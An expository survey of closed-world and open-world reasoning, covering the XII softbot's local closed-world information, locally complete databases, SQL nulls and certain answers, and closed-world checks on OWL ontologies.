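A robot that uses sensors to fill gaps in its knowledge needs to know when it can stop looking. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington faced this problem with a "softbot", a software robot that pursued its user's goals by issuing Unix commands. A user might ask it to write-protect every file in the directory /tex. If the directory holds five files and a classical planner such as STRIPS knows about only two, it would protect those two and, under the closed-world assumption, conclude that it has finished. Under the open-world assumption, it could protect all five and still not conclude that it has finished, because there might be a sixth. Shaked and Weld (2003), in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, wrote that for an agent on the internet the closed-world assumption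 is invalid, yet the open-world assumption "leads to paralysis".

In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) described XII, a planner that avoids both problems by recording which parts of its knowledge are complete. They called these records local closed-world information (LCW).

### What a directory listing establishes

The Unix command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. If XII runs it on /tex and gets back paper.tex and proofs.tex, it knows that these files are in the directory and that no others are. It cannot store a separate negative fact for every other file, because there is no end to the possible names. XII therefore keeps two stores. One contains ground facts, each marked true or false. The other contains completeness statements such as LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), where parent.dir(f, d) means that file f is in directory d. The general definition is

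LCW(Φ) holds if every ground instance of Φ that is true in the world is in the fact store.

To find out whether a fact holds, XII first looks in the fact store. If the fact is missing, XII checks whether a completeness statement covers it. If one does, the fact is false; otherwise, it is unknown.

| Question | In the fact store? | Does a completeness statement cover it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
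| Is paper.tex in /tex? | yes, marked true | no need to check | true |
| Is foo in /tex? | no | yes | false |
| Is foo in /papers? | no | no | unknown |

A programmer describes what each command observes, and XII derives the resulting completeness statements. It can also combine these statements. For example, if it has complete lists of Smith's files and of the files in /tex, it can list Smith's files in /tex without running another command.

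This allows XII to achieve goals about "all files". To print everything in /papers, it lists the directory, plans a print command for each file it finds, then carries out the plan. For some goals, XII doesn't need to know which files are in the directory. For example, it can use the command "chmod g+r *" to make the files in a directory readable by the user's group.

### How actions create and destroy completeness

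Observations can only add to XII's completeness statements, but changes can add or remove them. For example, deleting every file in /tex gives XII complete knowledge of the directory's contents, even if it knew nothing about them before.

Suppose XII has listed /papers with the length of each file, so it has a completeness statement for the files and another for their lengths. If it then compresses a file, it no longer knows that file's length, and the statement about lengths is no longer true. Golden and colleagues called this information loss. The statement about which files are in the directory is still true.

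Moving a new file into /papers, which is a case of domain growth, can also make the statement about lengths false, because XII may not know the new file's length. XII still knows which files are in the directory, since it moved the new one there itself. Moving a file out leaves the statement about lengths true, because XII still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

XII checks its plans for steps that would make its knowledge incomplete before a later step that needs it to be complete. It can move such a step earlier or later in the plan. If the step creates a file, XII can also measure the file's length or establish that the file is outside the relevant set. For example, if XII only needs the lengths of PostScript files, a new file in another format makes no difference.

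### The softbot experiments

A planner can also use completeness statements to recognize when further sensing would be redundant. Golden and colleagues gave the example of a softbot looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The softbot can stop if the airline has no such fare, provided it knows that the airline's answer covers all of the airline's flights. Otherwise it has to try every travel agent it can find, perhaps contacting the same one several times through different directories.

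To measure the savings, they ran the softbot with and without its completeness statements on two sets of Unix problems. The problems involved finding and moving files. One was to find a file of more than 5,000 words that contained the string "theorem". Both stores were empty at the start of each experiment, but their contents carried over from one problem to the next.

| Problem set | Completeness statements | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
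|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | no | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | no | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Completeness statements reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 13 on the first set and 2.5 on the second. With them, the softbot finished every problem. Without them, it reached the limit of 100 CPU seconds on eight problems in the first set and one in the second, so the table probably understates the difference. The gain was larger on the first set, which included unsolvable problems, where a softbot without completeness statements keeps looking for something that isn't there.

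*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni et al., 1997) later reported that the method cut the number of actions executed by a factor of one hundred. Each closed-world inference took about 2 milliseconds and each update about 1.2 milliseconds. The method is sound but incomplete, so it can miss a valid conclusion, but it made over 99% of the inferences the researchers wanted. These results cover speed and redundant sensing, but not how often a completeness statement was false because the file system had changed.

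According to Shaked and Weld, the planners also needed search rules written for each domain and did not scale well.

### Completeness from sensing and completeness by default

Under the closed-world assumption, a program infers that a file is absent because nothing it has stored implies that the file exists. XII instead bases this conclusion on having run a command that would have reported the file, so a reviewer can ask whether the command covered everything and whether anything has changed since.

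The answer to the first question depends on how the programmer described the sensor. Plain "ls", without "-a", leaves out files whose names begin with a dot. If a programmer gave "ls" and "ls -a" the same completeness effect, XII could conclude that a hidden file did not exist. Cameras are harder to describe correctly. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) considers a drone that assumes its image-processing software identifies every car in its camera's area of focus. This assumption is false whenever the software misses a car.

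Golden and colleagues assumed that XII's information was correct and that no hidden outside events would invalidate it, so the world had to change more slowly than XII could plan and act. If someone saves a new file in /papers just after XII lists the directory, XII will print the files on its list and wrongly conclude that it has printed them all. The running softbot relaxed this assumption by attaching expiry times to its facts and completeness statements, and by recovering from errors caused by incorrect information. An expiry time limits how long a false statement can last, but somebody has to estimate how quickly the directory changes. Error recovery is more likely to help when a file has disappeared, because the command to print it fails, than when a file has been added, which causes no error.

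An agent can reduce this risk by sensing just before it needs the information. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, showed that an agent with incomplete knowledge can use a fast procedure that is normally correct only for complete knowledge, if it gets the right sensing information at the right time.

Sometimes sensing is too dangerous. Golden and colleagues cite Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, and opening the wrong door kills him.

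Sensing also helps with the qualification problem only to a limited extent. A directory listing can be exhaustive because the operating system keeps track of the files, but there is no comparable list of the obstacles that might block a door.

### Completeness with exceptions

An LCW statement holds only if it covers everything that fits its description. Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, illustrated the drawback with an example. Suppose an agent knows that a.ps is the only PostScript file in a directory, and then moves in a file called *fig*, whose format it does not know. The statement that the agent knows all the PostScript files in the directory is now false, so the agent discards it. The agent can then no longer rule out that other files are PostScript files in that directory, although the move did not affect them.

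Their planning language can instead record that the directory contains no PostScript files except a.ps and possibly *fig*. In the later paper *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, Babaian and Schmolze applied this to a warehouse robot that may lift a box only if it contains nothing fragile. The robot knows that no box contains fragile goods, except possibly one marked *FragileStuff*. When a new box with unknown contents, Box10, arrives, the robot adds it as a second exception. It can still conclude that Box5 is safe to lift, without a list of everything in the warehouse.

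Doherty and colleagues also allowed completeness statements to have exceptions, by interpreting them with circumscription. In their example, the drone points its camera at a region and assumes it has seen every moving vehicle there except grey ones. It concludes it has seen a moving blue car in the region. It leaves open whether it has seen a grey car, a green car that may not be moving, or a yellow car that is not known to be in the region. Their procedure finds every conclusion that follows and runs in polynomial time if the completeness statements have a restricted form. However, they had not yet dealt with updating the statements after an action.

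### Databases that are complete in some areas

Database researchers had a similar problem with tables that were complete for some purposes but not others. Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, asked when an incomplete database can still give a complete answer. By his test, an answer is complete if adding any rows that might be missing would leave it unchanged.

*System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, Levy's patent on the method, has an example about films. One table lists films with their directors and years, and another lists what is showing in New York. If the film table is complete only for films made since 1965, a query for the directors of films now showing may miss some, because a cinema may be showing an older film. The answer is complete if the list of showings is complete and the film table is complete for every film on it.

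When a query contains negation, a missing row can make the answer wrong as well as incomplete. If someone asks for directors who have won an Oscar but not since 1965, a missing record of a later award can put a director on the list by mistake.

Levy also distinguished answers that are complete whatever rows the database contains from answers that are complete only for its current rows. The film table might not be guaranteed to list every film showing in New York, but still happen to include all of this week's films. His algorithm uses additional queries to look for such cases.

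Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues (2007), in *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases*, extended Levy's approach. They attach a "window of expertise" to each table, which is a condition that specifies where the table is complete. Their example is a computer science department's phone list, which is complete for members of the department but not for outside collaborators. In logic, its window says that

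∀x ∀y [Dept(x, CS) → (Tel(x, y) → the pair (x, y) is in the phone table)]

A table's window is the part of its subject for which it is complete, which in this example is the people in the department. Bart Delvaux is in the department, so any number the table does not list for him is not his. Leen Desmet is a philosopher outside the department, so an unlisted number might be hers. A window that covers everything gives Reiter's closed-world assumption for that table, and one that covers nothing gives the open-world assumption.

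This flexibility makes queries harder to answer. Finding the answers that hold whatever the missing facts are is coNP-hard in some cases, so no known algorithm is fast on all large databases. Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues therefore developed a faster method that may omit some of these answers but never includes a wrong one. It works if no table's window depends on that same table, either directly or through other tables.

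The windows usually come from an institution's rules rather than a sensor. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues describe county tax offices that each keep a register of car owners. When an owner moves from Queens to the Bronx, Queens sends the record to the Bronx and keeps a copy for a while. The Bronx register is therefore complete for Bronx residents, but not for Queens residents, some of whom also appear in it. According to the paper, such knowledge about completeness is often more permanent than the data. This is reasonable as long as the offices follow the procedure, but if Queens sends a record late, the window wrongly marks the Bronx register as complete for Bronx residents.

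The same distinction arises in recent work on machine learning. Programs for knowledge base completion learn to predict facts that are missing from a large collection. Standard training creates negative examples by replacing part of a stored fact at random and labels them false. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) objects that this treats statements the knowledge base leaves open the same as statements it contradicts. In Reiter's school, training might change "a teaches A" to "a teaches C" and label the result false, although it may be true if the records are incomplete.

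ClosureBench, a test of language models by Belardinelli and colleagues, includes a locally closed version of its problems. This version has the same facts and rules as the open-world and closed-world versions, but a line in its prompt lists the predicates for which the record is complete.

### Open-world planning for robots

In robotics, tests of planning often separate searching for a plan from finding out what is in the room. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a closed-world and an open-world test on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In the closed-world test, the planner receives a full and correct description of the scene. EvoPlan solved 90.3% of 134 tasks using the language model Qwen3-32B, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of them. In the open-world test, which combines exploring, planning and acting, EvoPlan's success rate was 98.5%. According to the paper, EvoPlan's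 two scores should not be compared because the tests measure different things.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) argues that a program that checks the safety of robot plans must use the open-world assumption, because a robot perceives only part of its surroundings. It rejects PDDL, a standard planning language, because PDDL treats unstated facts as false. Partial perception is a good reason not to assume that an unreported hazard is absent, but the checker still needs a policy for unknown facts. If it rejects only plans it can prove unsafe, a plan with an unreported hazard will pass under either the open-world or the closed-world assumption. If it accepts only plans it can prove safe, it will reject almost everything unless it has a source of negative facts, such as completeness statements backed by sensing.

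Other researchers let the robot add to its model. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a robot starts with a partial description of its surroundings and of what its actions do. When it cannot reach a goal under this model, it generates hypotheses about what might be missing, such as an object's location or an unlisted effect of an action. It makes a plan that includes steps to test the hypotheses the plan relies on. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, confirms or rejects each hypothesis, and the robot updates its model and replans if necessary.

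This process begins when the robot's model contains no way to reach the goal, so it suits cases where the model omits a useful object or action. Omitting an obstacle does not trigger it. If the model leaves out the wedge under the front door, it already contains a plan for leaving the room, so no failed search prompts the robot to hypothesize about the wedge.

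## Missing values in databases and answers that are certain

Levy's film table could lack whole rows. A table can also contain a row with a missing value, which relational databases mark with a null. SQL, the standard language for querying these databases, has special rules for nulls, under which a single null can remove correct answers from a result or add false ones.

### What a null can mean

*Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an employee table with a null for the chief executive's salary. The company may pay its chief executive in some other way, so that no salary exists and the column does not apply. Alternatively, the salary may be confidential, the data may come from a faulty source, or nobody may know why the null is there. A query for employees without a salary should return the chief executive if no salary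 exists but not if the salary is confidential, yet SQL uses the same null for both.

Most research assumes that a null marks a value that exists but is unknown. An incomplete database then represents a set of complete ones. Under the closed-world reading, this set contains every database that results from replacing each null with a value, while the open-world reading also allows rows to be added. The closed-world reading keeps Reiter's assumption that no rows are missing, but does not specify which values the nulls represent.

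An answer is certain if the query returns it on every complete database in the set, and possible if the query returns it on at least one. Let D be the incomplete database, Q the query and v a way of replacing nulls with values. Under the closed reading, Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Incomplete Data*, define the certain answers as

the rows t such that v(t) is in Q(v(D)) for every v

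Because v also applies to the row t, an answer can itself contain a null. An older definition keeps only the rows that appear in every complete answer. Libkin (2015), in *How to Define Certain Answers*, objects to this definition using a table containing (1, 2) and (3, null). If a query requests the whole table, the older definition returns only (1, 2). Under the closed reading, this answer implies that the table has one row, which is false whatever the null stands for.

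### One null among the payments

Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, show what SQL does with a bookseller's database of three orders (o1, o2 and o3), two customers (c1 and c2) and two payments.

| Customer | Order paid for |
|---|---|
| c1 | o1 |
| c2 | o2 |

A query for unpaid orders returns o3, and a query for customers without a paid order returns no customers. If a null replaces o2 in the second payment, the first query returns nothing and the second returns c2.

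The cause is SQL's three-valued logic. Comparing anything with a null, even another null, gives the truth value "unknown". SQL combines this value with others as follows.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The negation of unknown is unknown. When SQL selects rows, it keeps only those for which the condition is true.

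The first query selects orders that are NOT IN the list of paid orders, which now consists of o1 and a null. Comparing o3 with o1 gives false and comparing it with the null gives unknown, so both IN and NOT IN are unknown for o3. SQL therefore drops o3, and it drops o2 for the same reason.

The second query uses NOT EXISTS. For each customer, an inner query looks for an order that matches one of the customer's payments. For c2, all three comparisons are unknown, so the inner query returns no rows. The NOT EXISTS condition is therefore true, and SQL returns c2. In effect, the inner query treats "unknown" as "false", which NOT EXISTS then negates to "true".

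Neither query has any certain answers. The null could stand for o2 or o3, so neither order is certainly unpaid, and SQL's empty result is correct as a list of certain answers. It doesn't mean that customers have paid for everything. On the closed reading, at least one order is unpaid, because two payments cannot cover three orders. The other query's answer, c2, is a false positive, because the null could stand for o2.

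SQL can also miss certain answers. Guagliardo and Libkin's third query selects customers whose payment is for o2 or for something other than o2. Every payment meets this condition, but SQL returns only c1 because both comparisons evaluate to unknown for c2.

Nested negations can produce answers that are almost certainly false. In an example modelled on one from Console and colleagues, a bank has suspended its only account, number 1, and its table of reinstated accounts contains a single null in place of an account number. A query finds the accounts in good standing by taking the list of all accounts and removing those that are suspended and not reinstated. SQL cannot establish that account 1 is absent from the reinstated accounts, so it leaves account 1 out of the accounts to be removed. The query therefore returns account 1 as in good standing, which is true only if the missing number is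 1.

### Why negation makes certainty expensive

For queries without negation, certain answers are easy to find. Tomasz Imieliński and Witold Lipski proved in 1984 that a program can find them by treating each null as an ordinary value, different from all others, and running the query as usual. Researchers call this naive evaluation. A row without nulls appears in the result exactly when it is a certain answer, and the same holds for rows with nulls under the broader definition above.

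The proof relies on the fact that a query without negation matches a pattern of rows that share particular values. Filling in nulls cannot break a match that naive evaluation has found, because equal values stay equal. Adding rows cannot break it either, so every answer found this way is certain on both readings. Conversely, one way of filling in the nulls gives each one a new value that appears nowhere else. Naive evaluation amounts to running the query on that database, so it finds every certain answer.

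The method also works for some queries about "all" rows of a table, such as finding the students who take every course, under the closed reading but not the open one, where the table may not list every course.

With negation, naive evaluation can give wrong answers even on tiny tables. If one table contains only 1 and another contains only a null, subtracting the second from the first gives 1, although the null might stand for 1. Finding the certain answers is then coNP-hard on the closed reading, as it can be for databases with windows of expertise. The lecture slides *Incomplete Information* (2018) prove this with a problem about colouring graphs. A graph is three-colourable if one can colour its points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In the proof, each point of a graph gets its own null, and each line becomes a row with two nulls, so filling in the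 nulls is the same as colouring the points. The query is "Are there at least four different values, or a row with the same value twice?" The answer is certainly yes if and only if the graph is not three-colourable, so a fast method for finding certain answers would also solve this colouring problem quickly.

Certain answers are harder to compute under the open reading. An empty database could stand for any finite database, so a yes-or-no query is certainly true of it only if the query is true of every finite database. No algorithm can decide this for all queries in first-order logic, on which SQL's core is based.

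Guagliardo and Libkin point out that because SQL evaluates such queries efficiently, it provably cannot compute their certain answers. Any equally efficient method must sometimes return false positives or miss certain answers, but it need not do both. Guagliardo and Libkin chose to avoid false positives and accept that some certain answers will be missing.

### A pair of rewritten queries

Libkin's *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* had already described a method with this guarantee. The method computes the rows that are certainly in the answer and the rows that are certainly not. Computing the second set requires building combinations of all the values in the database, and some queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows.

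Guagliardo and Libkin replace the second set with one that is easier to compute. They rewrite a query Q as a pair of queries. Q⁺ returns only certain answers, and Q? covers everything that could be an answer. The main rules, adjusted for SQL's nulls, are listed below.

| Part of the query | In Q⁺ | In Q? |
|---|---|---|
| a stored table | the table | the table |
| A = B | known and equal | equal, or either is null |
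| A ≠ B | known and different | different, or either is null |
| Q₁ minus Q₂ | rows of Q₁⁺ that match nothing in Q₂? | Q₁? minus Q₂⁺ |

Two rows match if some way of filling in the nulls makes them identical. If x and y are unknown values, (x, 2, y) matches (2, x, 3), because x could be 2 and y could be 3. But (x, 3, y) doesn't match (2, x, 3), because x would have to be both 2 and 3.

The rule for subtraction prevents the false positives by keeping a row only if it is certainly in the first set and could not be in the second. To find customers without a paid order, the program subtracts everyone who might have one. Customer c2 has a payment with a null, so the program removes c2 and correctly returns nobody. In SQL, this requires adding "or the payment's order is null" to the condition inside NOT EXISTS. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) shows that NOT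 IN is equivalent to NOT EXISTS with null checks of this kind, which explains why the query for unpaid orders returned no false positives.

The nested example needs both possible and certain answers. To find accounts in good standing, the program subtracts those that might still be suspended. It finds those by taking the suspended accounts and subtracting only the ones that are certainly reinstated. Account 1 is not certainly reinstated, so the program counts it as possibly suspended and does not report it as in good standing.

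However, Q⁺ can miss answers that are certain. It still misses c2 in the query for payments that are for o2 or for something else, because it tests each half of the condition separately and requires a known value in both.

### Tests on a business benchmark

In 2016 Guagliardo and Libkin tested the method on TPC-H, a standard benchmark with data about customers, orders and suppliers. They used four queries with negation, some from the benchmark and some adapted from a textbook. The benchmark's data has no nulls, so they inserted some at random in columns that allowed them.

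To count false positives, they generated 100 small databases at each null rate from 0.5% to 10% and ran each query five times on each database. All the queries returned false answers even when only 0.5% of the values were null. In extreme cases, almost all the answers were false. These figures are lower bounds, because the programs that checked the answers could not detect every false one.

The speed tests used databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, with 1% to 5% nulls. For half of the queries, the rewritten version took 1% to 4% longer than the original.

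Another query became more than a thousand times faster when rewritten. It looked for customers with healthy balances and no orders, who might be likely to buy. If even one order has a null for its customer, that order could belong to anyone, so no customer is certain to have no orders. The rewritten query stops when it finds such an order and returns an empty list, whereas the original spends most of its time collecting wrong answers. The empty list is a fair result for a test of correctness, but a sales department would probably prefer a list with a few mistakes.

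The last query looked for orders that did not include parts of a given colour from suppliers in a given country. Its rewritten version ran at half the speed of the original on 1 gigabyte of data and a quarter of the speed on 10 gigabytes. Reaching even these speeds required further rewriting by hand, because database systems plan queries with many "or" conditions badly. Before that, the system could have examined about 10¹⁸ combinations of rows.

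On the small databases, the rewritten queries removed the false positives and kept every certain answer that SQL had found. Console and colleagues report less favourable results from a later study. Q⁺ still returned only correct answers, but the share of correct answers it found fell quickly as the number of nulls grew.

### Almost certain answers

Another response is to accept answers that are almost certain. Suppose a null is equally likely to stand for any of *k* values. An answer is almost certain if its probability of being correct approaches 1 as *k* grows. Libkin proved in 2018 that for standard query languages this probability always approaches either 0 or 1, and that the almost certain answers are exactly those that naive evaluation returns. Naive evaluation assumes that a null doesn't equal any particular value in the database, which is likely to be true when *k* is large.

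Liu, Libkin and Ternovska (2026), in *Almost Certain Query Answering over Incomplete Relational and Graph Data*, extended the result to values that are not equally likely, provided that the probability of the most common value shrinks towards zero as the number of values grows. They also extended it to graph databases. Their example is a clinical trial that needs a control group of patients without a genetic disorder coded G10. Naive evaluation includes a patient whose diagnosis code is missing. There are more than 12,000 codes, so if no single code is very likely, the missing one is probably not G10.

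In their experiments on TPC-H and the graph benchmark LDBC, answers in some cases quickly reached a probability of at least 80% with 5% nulls. In other cases, with negation over many nulls or very uneven data, the probability rose too slowly to be useful.

In the clinical example, the likelihood of G10 depends on why the code is missing. If the laboratory result is pending because a doctor suspects this disorder, G10 is far more likely than it would be if all the codes were equally likely. *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (2026) finds certain answers often too pessimistic and possible answers too permissive. It uses explicit models of how values come to be missing.

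Constraints on the data also affect which answers are certain. Naive evaluation returns c2 as a customer without a paid order, because it treats the null as different from o1, o2 and o3. But if the bookseller accepts payments only for orders in its table, the null must stand for one of those three, so c2 certainly has a paid order. Console and colleagues explain that with constraints, an answer's probability can approach a number between 0 and 1. For example, if the null is equally likely to stand for each of the three orders, o3 is unpaid with probability two-thirds.

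### What database users want

Toussaint and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work with databases. The survey had 175 participants, 94 of whom completed it, and about three-quarters were practitioners rather than academics. They were recruited through mailing lists, Reddit and similar channels, so the percentages are only a rough guide to database users in general.

More than 80% of participants encountered nulls often or regularly. Participants could choose several meanings for a null, and they chose 23 different combinations. Over 85% thought a null could mean that a value was inapplicable, and over 60% thought it could mean that there was no information about the value. Only about 40% chose the meaning used in most of the theory, that a value exists but is unknown.

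Participants in the survey also constructed the answers they wanted from queries on small databases. For each query without negation, more than 90% wanted what SQL returns. For a query with NOT IN, only 15% did, and the rest wanted more rows. For a query with NOT EXISTS, 78% were content with SQL's answer. Participants therefore largely preferred NOT EXISTS, which listed a customer as having no paid order without support from the data, to NOT IN, which returned nothing.

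Some survey respondents wanted queries to return more rows, some wanted fewer rows with better guarantees, and others wanted a warning. Neither their jobs nor the meanings they gave to nulls predicted their preferences. Toussaint and colleagues concluded that research on unknown values and certain answers had addressed a very narrow part of what practitioners need. They recommended more work on inapplicable values and on nulls that carry no information, and suggested that a system could keep SQL's current behaviour but explain how nulls affected an answer.

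They also called for more research on queries that compute totals and averages, which are common in practice. *Knowledge-Preserving Certain Answers for SQL-like Queries* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and Libkin, 2020) had extended the definition of certain answers towards such queries, but the 2022 paper found no generally accepted definition and no developed algorithms.

### Doing without nulls

Some researchers would remove nulls from query languages. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) begins with three ways to subtract one table from another in SQL, which would all give the same result if there were no nulls. But if the first table contains 1 and a null, and the second contains only a null, NOT IN returns nothing, NOT EXISTS returns both rows, and EXCEPT returns only 1, because it treats two nulls as equal.

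Nulls also undermine rules that database systems could use to simplify queries. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (2026) studies when the answers to one query always include the answers to another. It describes two genealogy queries for which this holds on complete data but fails when somebody's parent is unknown. Its test for data with nulls can require checking 2ⁿ small databases, where *n* is the number of variables in the first query that could be null without affecting how its rows join.

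Aref and colleagues argue that SQL doesn't need a third truth value. Earlier work had shown that ordinary true-or-false logic can express the same queries, and the two logics give the same results on all but one of the queries in the TPC-H and TPC-DS benchmarks. In a user study they cite, people preferred the two-valued version by about two to one.

A designer can remove the nulls as well by giving each column its own table. The bookseller would have one table linking payments to customers and another linking payments to orders. The payment with the unknown order would appear in the first table but not the second. Aref and colleagues report that Rel, a query language designed this way, is in commercial use.

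This makes queries easier to understand, but it does not make their answers certain. The second payment now matches no order, so ordinary queries again return c2 as a customer without a paid order, and they list both o2 and o3 as unpaid although the payment may be for one of them. The missing value is now a missing row, and the programmer still has to decide whether that means there was no order or nobody recorded which order it was.

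## Open-world ontologies and closed-world constraints

The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for writing ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define the terms of a subject and state general facts about them. OWL makes the open-world assumption, which suits data gathered from many places but makes gaps and mistakes in a record hard to detect. Researchers have proposed several ways to add closed-world checks, and W3C now has a separate language, SHACL, for such checks.

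### Classes, properties and things without names

OWL is based on description logics, a family of languages that are mostly fragments of first-order logic. Their designers restricted what the languages can express so that a program can always work out what follows. A description logic has names for individuals (Ana), for classes (Patient) and for properties, which relate one individual to another (hasBloodType). An interpretation consists of a set of things, called the domain, and a mapping from each individual name to a thing in the domain, each class name to a set of those things, and each property name to a set of pairs of them.

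The axiom C ⊑ D means that everything in class C is also in class D. Either C or D can be a compound class.

| Expression | The things it covers |
|---|---|
| ∃R.C | those related by R to at least one member of C |
| ∀R.C | those related by R only to members of C |
| ≤1 R | those related by R to at most one thing |

The symbol ⊤ stands for the class of all things, so ∃R.⊤ covers whatever has any value for R.

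The domain can contain things that have no name. *Reconciling Description Logics and Rules* (Motik and Rosati, 2010) gives an example with two axioms: every person has a spinal column, and whatever has a spinal column is a vertebrate. If the only stated fact is that Bob is a person, a reasoner (a program that derives consequences) infers that Bob is a vertebrate and that at least one spinal column exists, although the ontology names none. It also infers that all people are vertebrates, including those the ontology doesn't mention.

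This is the main attraction of open-world semantics for a medical terminology, which consists largely of general statements about kinds of things. No one lists every patient's spinal column, and a program that assumed the unlisted ones did not exist would contradict the axiom. Open-world semantics also suits data on the web, where no source is complete. *SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) explains that a key aim of OWL was to let programs infer missing facts from incomplete data. One clinic may publish a patient's allergies and another her blood type. OWL is monotonic, so combining the two never cancels a conclusion drawn from either. The clinics may also use different names for the same person, so OWL does not assume that different names refer to different things.

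### Three surprises in a patient's record

Suppose a hospital stores four facts about Ana:

- Patient(Ana)
- treatedBy(Ana, Ward7)
- hasMother(Ana, Maria)
- hasMother(Ana, MrsLopez)

Its ontology contains three axioms, which the person who wrote them meant as checks on the data:

- Patient ⊑ ∃hasBloodType.⊤ (every patient has a blood type)
- ⊤ ⊑ ∀treatedBy.Doctor (whatever treats somebody is a doctor)
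- Patient ⊑ ≤1 hasMother (a patient has at most one mother)

The record looks wrong on all three counts, yet an OWL reasoner finds no error in it.

Ana has no recorded blood type, but the first axiom requires only that she have one. Every interpretation that satisfies the axioms gives her a blood type, which may be an unnamed individual. Motik and Rosati discuss the same problem with social security numbers. They point out that first-order logic cannot express a check that each person's number is on file, because the check concerns the records rather than the world they describe.

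The second axiom is a range axiom, which gives the class that a property's values belong to. Somebody has entered a ward, Ward7, in the doctor field, so the reasoner concludes that Ward7 is a doctor. It would find a contradiction only if the ontology also stated that Ward7 is a ward and that no ward is a doctor.

The reasoner infers from the third axiom that Maria and MrsLopez are the same woman. This may be right, since one clerk could have used a first name and another a surname. If they are two women, the reasoner will detect the error only after somebody declares them different.

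Adding those declarations turns the second and third mistakes into contradictions. But an inconsistent ontology entails every sentence, so inconsistency is an awkward way to detect a single wrong field. Such declarations also don't help with the blood type.

### Adding closure to an ontology

Boris Motik, Ian Horrocks and Ulrike Sattler proposed dividing the axioms into two groups. The reasoner draws inferences from the ordinary axioms but only checks the others, which are integrity constraints. It checks them in minimal interpretations, where nothing is true except what the data and the ordinary axioms require. If the hospital's three axioms are all constraints, then in the minimal interpretation Ana has no blood type and Ward7 is not a doctor, so the reasoner reports both problems.

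The result depends on how the modeller divides the axioms. If the blood-type axiom is also an ordinary axiom, perhaps because the hospital imported a medical ontology that contains it, the minimal interpretation gives Ana an unnamed blood type and the check passes. A minimal interpretation can also contain individuals that the axioms don't require. In an example from Oudshoorn and colleagues, John is a pet owner whose only recorded pet is a hamster called Ace. The ontology states that every pet owner has a pet, which is already true of John, and the check is whether all his pets are hamsters. The usual construction still creates a new, unnamed pet for each pet owner. Nothing implies that John's second pet is a hamster, so the check fails.

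In 2010, Jiao Tao and colleagues kept OWL's notation but gave selected axioms a closed-world meaning. Under their reading, Ana passes the blood-type check only if the ontology entails a particular blood type for her, and different names refer to different things unless the axioms entail otherwise. The same line of OWL can then be an inference rule in one file and a check in another, so a reader has to know which meaning applies.

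Motik and Rosati put the difference into the notation. They combine a description logic with rules that use two operators. K P holds if P is true in every interpretation the program still considers possible, and "not P" holds if P is false in at least one of them. The program keeps this set of interpretations as large as the axioms and rules allow, so it knows no more than it has to. Adapted to the hospital, their rules for social security numbers become

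- K TypeOnFile(x) ← K hasBloodType(x, y)
- false ← K Patient(x), not TypeOnFile(x)

The arrow means "if", and deriving "false" signals an error. Ana has some blood type in every interpretation, but the type is A in one and O in another, so K hasBloodType(Ana, y) holds for no y. The second rule therefore flags her record. If the first rule had contained K ∃y hasBloodType(x, y) instead, her record would have passed, because it is known that Ana has some blood type.

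Both versions have uses. Motik and Rosati describe a travel-advice program that recommends cities with somewhere to relax. Its ontology includes the rule that seaside cities have beaches, so it recommends Barcelona even if its data doesn't name a beach there. A separate constraint requires the name of the sea for each seaside city, because the program prints that name.

In the logic that Motik and Rosati started from, a program could avoid an error by treating two people as one. If Bo's blood test is on file and a rule makes it an error for Ana's to be missing, it follows in that logic that Ana is Bo. Motik and Rosati prevented this by assuming that different names refer to different things unless something implies otherwise.

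Reasoning in the combined language is undecidable, even under standard restrictions on the two parts. Motik and Rosati restored decidability by limiting the rules to named individuals. With that limit, reasoning is in most cases no harder than in the more difficult of the two parts alone.

### Declaring predicates complete

A simpler idea is to list the predicates for which the data is complete. A closed predicate then holds of exactly the things the data lists for it, while an open predicate may hold of others too. Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018), in *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*, suggest closing predicates whose data comes from a curated database and leaving open those whose data a program has extracted from the web. They also cite OpenStreetMap, where one might treat the geographical data as complete and the annotations as incomplete.

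Closing a predicate can make queries much harder, because the program has to reason by cases. Suppose every patient has a blood group, the closed class BloodGroup contains only A, B, AB and O, and the query is whether any two patients who have been in contact share a group. If many groups are missing from the records, "yes" is certain only if every way of filling them in produces a match. This is the same graph-colouring problem that makes certain answers hard to find in tables with nulls, but with four colours instead of three. If BloodGroup were open, each patient with a missing group could have an unnamed group that nobody else has, so the program would only need to compare the recorded groups.

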